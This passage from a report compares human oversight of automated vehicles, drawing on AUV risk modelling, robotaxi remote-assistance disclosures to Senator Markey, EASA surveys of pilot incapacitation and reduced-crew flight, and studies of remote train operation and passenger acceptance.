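3. It weights the two factors according to how autonomous the vehicle is. Thieme and Utne put the REMUS 100 at level 7 on a ten-level scale, which gives the vehicle 65% of the weight and the people 35%.
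4. It converts the result into a probability that the collaboration is "inadequate". A low rating contributes a 90% chance, a medium rating 10% and a high rating 1%.

If the vehicle performs at a medium level and the people at a low level, the chance of inadequate collaboration is 0.65 × 10% + 0.35 × 90%, or 38%. If the ratings are reversed, the chance rises to 62%. Poor vehicle performance raises the chance more than poor operator performance does because of the weights in step 3, which Thieme and Utne chose without comprehensive data to support them.

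For NTNU's vehicle, the model gave a 71.5% chance that collaboration would be adequate and a 28.5% chance that it would be inadequate. Inadequate collaboration makes a mission more likely to fail, but the model does not calculate by how much, so the 28.5% is not a mission failure rate.

Thieme and Utne then changed one input at a time to see which mattered most. The table shows the change in the chance of adequate collaboration, in percentage points.

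| Input | Changed to its best state | Changed to its worst state |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the vehicle's autonomous functions | +7.1 | More than −25 |
| Vehicle's awareness of its situation | +4.4 | More than −25 |
| Operators' training | +5.8 | −2.5 |
| Operators' experience | +5.3 | −2.2 |
| Communication between operators | No improvement | −0.2 |

Training and experience already have poor ratings in the model, so they have little room to get worse. Two operators gave the ratings after only 12 missions at the laboratory, so a more experienced team could get a different result.

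The small effect of communication is also weak evidence against working as a crew, because it results largely from the high weight given to the vehicle during a mission. The case study leaves out deployment and recovery, when people have to coordinate on deck, because there were too few data. It also cannot show what a colleague might catch while inspecting the vehicle before launch, although the inquiry into Autosub2 thought that vehicle's fault most likely arose during manufacturing or maintenance.

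The model is useful for deciding what to investigate. It suggests, for instance, that better training and more reliable vehicles would both help NTNU. To test its numbers, researchers would need to predict the results of many new missions and compare the predictions with what happened.

### How many people assist Waymo's cars

Driverless taxis operate in a much busier environment than AUVs. Companies began to reveal more about the taxis' human assistants in 2026. In February, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven US companies asking about these workers. A day later, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of the company's assistants were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

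Waymo (2026) counted about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, but some are parked or charging. The fleet covers four million miles each week, so if the cars average 20 mph while driving, about 1,200 would be on the road at any moment, or 17 per assistant.

This is still not a supervision ratio as the term is used for drones, because nobody watches those 17 cars. Waymo's assistants wait in a shared pool, and the software sends each request to someone trained to handle it. The assistant answers, usually within seconds, then returns to the pool and may next help a car in another city. In its letter to Markey, Waymo contrasts this with an airline dispatcher, who follows a flight throughout its journey.

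Staffing also limits how much help the cars can receive. Seventy people on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of attention a week. For 400,000 weekly rides, that averages at most one minute and 46 seconds per ride, even if every assistant is always busy. The real average must be lower, because assistants need spare time to answer quickly. A few difficult rides could still take much longer.

These are the company's own figures, and they exclude other support workers, such as mechanics and the staff who prepare cars for passengers. As on the metro, a service without drivers still needs people who can go to the vehicle.

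### What remote assistants may do

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, does not let its remote staff drive them (Aurora, 2026). Staff can give advice, for example by explaining an unusual road closure, and the truck acts on it only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck should perform a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the motorway. The table combines the companies' letters with figures on communication delay from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

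| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | One-way communication delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | US and Philippines | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Assess a scene and suggest a path | US | 333 milliseconds at worst |
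| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | Nevada | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 to it |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a driving choice | Michigan | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | US | 200 milliseconds |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |

Waymo and Tesla both avoid having remote staff steer cars at normal traffic speeds. Waymo's closest tool to remote driving lets specially trained US staff prompt a car that has stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. By February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training. Tesla's tool gives staff more control, but they can take over only when the car is stopped or almost stopped.

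Markey's office considers the differences in delay a serious risk, citing research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay must be to make remote assistance dangerous. An extra 100 milliseconds for a message from the Philippines matters little when the person there takes several seconds to answer.

Working conditions differ too. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora uses 12-hour day and night shifts. Zoox tracks its staff's workload and may reduce the number of available cars when it is too high. On a day with many problems, this would keep the active fleet within what staff can handle better than a fixed number of cars per person would.

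### How often the cars need help

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles received human help. Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of its software because its cars request information even when they could continue safely, and usually resolve the question before anyone answers. This argument supports publishing more detail, such as how often an answer changed the car's plan, more than it supports publishing nothing, because even unnecessary requests take up staff time.

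Motional did release one trend. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. The company attributes the drop to better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles. But shares alone cannot show that its cars need less help. For every 100 interactions in 2022, the same drop would result if obstacle interactions fell from 90 to fewer than one while the others stayed at ten, or if obstacle interactions stayed at 90 while the others rose from ten to 1,410.

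Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, but that many sent requests for confirmation at once. This peak in requests caused a backlog that delayed some cars and added to congestion.

Crash records are better than intervention records because US companies have to report certain crashes to the road safety regulator, and outside researchers can examine the reports. Waymo calculated that over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. That distance is large enough to be informative, but the figure covers the cars and their human assistants together, so it cannot show how safe the cars would be without help.

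Nuro reports no at-fault incidents in 1.7 million autonomous miles. This is much weaker evidence about fatal crashes, because they are rare even with ordinary drivers. Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven in the US, so ordinary drivers would have about a 98% chance of covering Nuro's distance without a death.

### When the assistant gives the wrong answer

All the companies told Markey that their vehicles can reject dangerous advice. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

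An automated car can check a path that a person suggests against its own sensor data. But when it requests help interpreting a sign or signal, it may have no reliable interpretation of its own to compare with the person's answer, in which case that answer goes unchecked.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) suggests that a slow connection or the assistant's unfamiliarity with US rules may have contributed, but the NTSB finding it cites establishes neither. The office also announced plans for a bill that would set standards for assistants' location, qualifications and communication delays, and require reporting. Reporting would help most with this kind of error if it covered wrong answers that caused no harm, since the same answer could be dangerous on another street.

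### Copied crews or simpler surroundings

Most of these operations succeeded without recreating a two-pilot crew. Platform doors keep people off the track, so a metro train doesn't need anyone to watch for them. Rio Tinto's private railway and Wing's closed test areas also remove hazards that a second person might otherwise have to notice. An AUV in open water can float to the surface if something goes wrong.

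The robotaxi record is harder to explain this way because robotaxis drive among pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. Waymo chooses its cities and service areas, but it cannot keep other traffic off the streets. Capable automation therefore accounts for more of Waymo's record than of the ore trains' record. Still, a robotaxi can slow down or stop, which gives a remote assistant time that a co-pilot often lacks.

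All these systems retain some of the second pilot's work. Wing's pilots and observers train in crew resource management, and a Waymo assistant checks situations that the car's software flags as unclear. But the checking is mostly one-way, because the software can reject the assistant's suggestions but the assistant cannot watch the car's other decisions and object to them.

Companies also tend to automate the easiest work first, which makes simple comparisons with human drivers misleading. Suppose easy routes have one accident per million trips and difficult routes have five, regardless of who drives. If a company automates the easy routes and leaves the difficult ones to drivers, its driverless vehicles will appear five times safer. A fair test would put both on the same routes, in the same weather, and count the human help each received.

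Such a test would still say little about replacing an airliner's second pilot, because an airliner cannot stop and wait for help.

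## What pilots, operators and passengers report

Service records show crashes, aborted missions and cancelled trains, but they usually do not show that a pilot dozed off for two minutes on a quiet flight, so researchers have to ask about such lapses. Surveys and interviews can also uncover workarounds, such as flying while ill, and show whether people would accept a new job or ride on a train without staff. They cannot measure accident risk, because people often don't know which of their mistakes nearly caused an accident.

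### The European survey on incapacitation

Roelen, Simons and colleagues surveyed European pilots in November and December 2023 for EASA's eMCO project (*Report on pilot incapacitation management*, 2024). They distributed an online questionnaire through airlines and pilot unions and analysed 6,300 responses. Another 4,646 people started the questionnaire but did not finish it. Just over half of the respondents were captains, and the average respondent had flown about 9,300 hours.

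The researchers asked pilots how often they had encountered various kinds of incapacitation in their careers and invited them to describe what happened. Of the 4,161 answers specific enough to classify, 39% mentioned fatigue, 28% stomach illness, 14% infections such as flu, and 10% ear, nose and throat problems. These percentages count a pilot who reported fatigue "many times" the same as one who reported a single stomach illness. Since pilots typically described stomach illness as happening once or twice, the gap between it and fatigue is probably wider than the percentages suggest.

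Fatigue is the problem pilots mention most, but regulators usually treat it separately from incapacitation, which they define in medical terms. Roelen and colleagues conclude that a monitoring system for eMCO should detect severe fatigue as well as medical events such as heart attacks and seizures.

Many respondents had fallen asleep in flight or seen a colleague do so, and many blamed exhausting rosters. Some had flown with an infection because they did not trust local medical services or felt pressured by their company. Official records are unlikely to contain much of this. Roelen and colleagues also cite research suggesting that medical examiners miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots fear losing their licences if they admit to them.

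The table gives the average rates that Roelen and colleagues calculated from the pilots' own counts.

| What the pilot reported | Average rate |
|---|---|
| Asking whether a colleague was fit to fly, because of suspected fatigue | Once every 172 flight hours |
| Noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague | Once every 435 hours |
| Feeling ill and almost unfit to fly | Once every 625 hours |
| Taking control because of a colleague's subtle incapacitation | Once every 1,667 hours |
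| Taking control because of a colleague's total incapacitation | Once every 10,000 hours |

The pilots' last figure is more than 200 times the rate in earlier research, which found at most 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. At the earlier rate, the 6,300 respondents together would have encountered only about 26 cases in their careers.

Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. The questionnaire did not define total incapacitation, so some pilots may have counted sleeping colleagues. Extreme answers also have a large effect on the average. One respondent's answers implied a takeover from a totally incapacitated colleague every 30 flight hours. If one pilot in 333 gave that answer and everyone else reported no takeovers, the average would still be one every 10,000 hours.

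Recruitment may also have inflated the figures. The unions that helped distribute the questionnaire oppose eMCO, and pilots learned from its introduction that the research concerned smaller crews. Those with strong views or bad experiences had more reason to finish it. The earlier research is therefore a better guide to how often pilots collapse, while the survey is better evidence that pilots regularly watch each other for tiredness and sometimes cover for it.

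Respondents judged a colleague's fitness to fly mostly by signs visible from the next seat. More than half had used closed eyes as a sign, and about a third had used a lack of response. A pilot left alone during cruise would have no colleague there to notice these signs.

### Sleep inertia in oneself and in others

About three-quarters of the pilots had experienced sleep inertia in flight, and they estimated that it lasted 17 minutes on average. Laboratory studies, none of which tested pilots, have found effects lasting about twice as long. One possible reason is that people feel awake before their performance has fully recovered.

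The symptoms pilots described fit this explanation. Roelen and colleagues sorted random samples of 340 answers about the pilots' own sleep inertia and 340 about their colleagues'. Abnormal or incoherent responses made up 3% of the symptoms pilots noticed in themselves and 25% of those they noticed in others. The 3% is only two or three answers, since most pilots named no symptoms of their own. Even so, the difference suggests that a pilot who has just woken up should not be the only judge of their own fitness to fly.

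### Consulting manufacturers, airlines and unions

The eMCO project also set up a consultation group. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists its members, including the manufacturers Airbus, Dassault and Embraer, the airline association IATA, two pilots' organisations, air traffic controllers and regulators. The group met online three times between June 2023 and January 2025, with eight to 11 outside experts at each meeting. Airbus is listed as attending only the last meeting, after the A350 experiment had finished.

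The subject became so sensitive that EASA asked the researchers to stop promoting their website and decided against presentations at public conferences. The researchers had planned a public final event for at least 50 people, but held a restricted one for 28. The consultation is therefore a record of what a few representatives said in closed meetings, and does not show how widely pilots or airline managers share their views.

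Representatives often raised concerns that did not follow from their employers' commercial interests. *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting* (Ferraiuolo, 2024) records the questions they asked in February 2024. Ney Ricardo Moscati of Embraer wondered whether pilots could sleep on command. Rui Pombal of IATA asked whether the project would study how to detect sleep inertia in a pilot woken for an emergency. Tanja Harter of the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots across Europe, asked about fatigue that builds up over months or years of such flights.

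Juan Carlos Lozano, representing the international pilots' federation IFALPA, noted that the proposal would not change licensing requirements, so an airline could leave a first officer with the minimum experience alone at the controls. He wanted the researchers to treat this as the worst case. Most first officers in the A350 experiment were senior, so it did not show how one with minimum experience would cope. The A320 experiment only partly answered Moscati's question, because its first officers arrived short of sleep. The researchers expected their simulator studies to produce only "anecdotal evidence".

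### The unions' case and the manufacturers' case

The unions argue that eMCO does not solve a safety problem. Lozano, who is also ECA's technical board director, called the proposal "commercially driven", according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*. He wants new cockpit technology to show a clear safety benefit and to complement two pilots instead of replacing one. The unions also cite the eMCO project's conclusion that equivalent safety has not been shown.

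Pilots have an interest in keeping two people at the controls, because smaller crews would mean fewer jobs. Some could lose more than others. EU rules let pilots aged 60 to 64 fly commercially only in a multi-pilot crew, and some younger pilots have medical certificates that require a qualified colleague. Roelen and colleagues expect the current rules to exclude both groups from eMCO. The pilots' interest is a reason to check their unions' claims against other evidence, but the experiments support the unions' concern about losing the cross-check.

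The manufacturers, who took the idea to EASA, argue that new equipment and help from the ground could make up for the missing pilot. Airbus says it already has autopilots that keep working through some system failures. It has also built aircraft that can automatically start an emergency descent or follow a collision-avoidance instruction. These functions could help protect the aircraft until the resting pilot took over.

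There is also a safety argument for planned rest. At the February 2024 workshop, DLR's Dorothee Fischer described eMCO segments as a way to manage fatigue, since a pilot who has slept should be more alert later in the flight. But manufacturers also have a commercial interest. EASA's researchers list efficiency as one of the motives for studying smaller crews, and an airliner that could fly longer routes with only two pilots would appeal to airlines. Ryanair's chief executive, Michael O'Leary, has gone further, saying he would like a single pilot to fly the airline's Boeing 737s.

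Both sides could cite the survey. If pilots already fall asleep unintentionally, a planned rest might be safer than an unplanned one. But the pilots who complained about fatigue mostly wanted better rosters, which an airline could provide without leaving anyone alone at the controls. The survey cannot show which remedy would prevent more accidents.

### What drone operators need from their displays

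Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 experts on uncrewed vehicles over four months in 2012. They approached military sites and a commercial drone company, and the participants were unpaid volunteers. Twenty-two had controlled vehicles, 19 had operated sensors and 11 had commanded missions; some had done more than one of these jobs.

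The interviews had three stages. Six experts first helped correct a list of the tasks involved in a mission. Another 13 then marked how much of each task automation did at the time, and how much it should ideally do in about 20 years, when one person might manage several vehicles. The last eight reviewed what information people and automation would need to exchange to detect problems.

Cook and Smallman concluded that existing displays did not meet operators' needs and would be even less suitable for supervising several vehicles. Their task list suggests why, since operators must watch readings such as oil level, engine temperature and pressure, and also judge how serious a deviation is, whether there is time to correct it and how risky it is to continue the mission. A display that shows only an engine temperature leaves the operator to work out whether the drone can still get home. With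 several drones, the supervisor would also need to know whether the automated monitors were working.

This agrees with the simulated drone missions, in which unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting. But the interviews predate today's drone displays, so they are better evidence about the questions a supervisor has to answer than about current equipment.

Cook and Smallman asked the experts about the work and left the display design to specialists in human performance. They did not ask which designs the experts preferred, because their earlier research had found that people's intuitions about displays can be wrong, and an operator may like a realistic picture that makes the task harder.

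### Future remote train operators and controllers

*Remote control concept for automated trains as a fallback system* (Cogan and Milius, 2023) describes a trial in Berlin in which potential users tried a simulated workstation. Thirteen students with railway knowledge drove a stranded train about nine kilometres at up to 40 km/h, once with a model of a locomotive's driving desk and once with a joystick. They preferred the driving desk. When asked what was missing, they most often mentioned audio warnings and other sound from the train.

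Seven train drivers, 11 signallers or dispatchers, and eight students or members of the university's railway department then tried an improved workstation. They waited for about two minutes until a sensor failed, then drove the train to the next station. All three groups reacted fairly positively, but the drivers gave the lowest average scores on nearly every measure of user experience. They found the system significantly less attractive and stimulating than the signallers did. Drivers may be more aware of what a screen leaves out, or they may be protecting a job they know, but the scores alone cannot show which.

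Participants rated their workload low, at 26 to 38 out of 100 depending on the group, and their awareness of the situation above 70%. Cogan and Milius checked the awareness ratings by asking factual questions about the drive. The drivers' test results were consistent with their ratings for noticing and understanding what was happening, but the reported results did not cover predicting what would happen next. The test was also easy, because the operators knew that a failure was coming and had no other work. Their low workload ratings are therefore weak evidence of the workload of an operator who receives an alarm during another task.

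Railway staff in the Dutch simulation of GoA2 overall gave top priority to a well-functioning system, followed by a say in its development and enough training. Europe's Rail had asked 26 controllers and drivers to rank ten of 15 factors that might help or hinder the change, and 22 gave usable answers. Drivers ranked the risk of losing skills in their top five, but controllers did not. The controllers' wish to be involved fits their measured workload, which rose because the new system did not match how they normally handled delays.

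### Which trains passengers would choose

Europe's Rail also surveyed 519 people from 23 European countries about automated trains. Most joined through a commercial panel that paid them €1.50 each, and some through social media. Their average age was 37, 61% were men, and almost half lived in southern Europe, so the sample is too skewed to represent European passengers as a whole.

Respondents read a description of each Grade of Automation and chose the one they would find most acceptable. Of the respondents, 47% chose GoA3, which has an attendant on board but no driver in the cab, and 36% chose GoA2. Only 10% chose GoA1, where a person does most of the driving, and 7% chose GoA4, which has no staff on board. Most respondents therefore found automation with staff on board most acceptable.

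Europe's Rail interprets the 7% as the share who accept unattended trains. The question doesn't support this, because someone who prefers GoA3 might still board a GoA4 train. On another question, 53% had no preference between human and autonomous operation, while 35% preferred a human and 12% preferred automation.

On a five-point scale, passengers also rated the importance of having staff on board at an average of 3.8, and statements accepting remote alternatives at 3.5. In earlier studies that Europe's Rail reviewed, passengers worried about being alone during an assault or a medical emergency. A remote train operator could move the train to a station but could not give first aid, so better driving software would not remove this concern.

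Stated preferences may change once people have used a driverless train. In one of the earlier studies, people with experience of autonomous vehicles were three times as likely as others to strongly support driverless trains. Experience may have reassured them, but people who already liked the technology may have been more willing to try it. Passengers have used driverless metros for decades, so a survey about an unfamiliar train may underestimate how many people would eventually ride one.

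Passengers' confidence is also a poor measure of safety. In a study of Sydney's trains, 60% of participants wanted to keep a visible driver's cab even on a fully automated train. The cab might persuade more people to board, but it would have no operational use.
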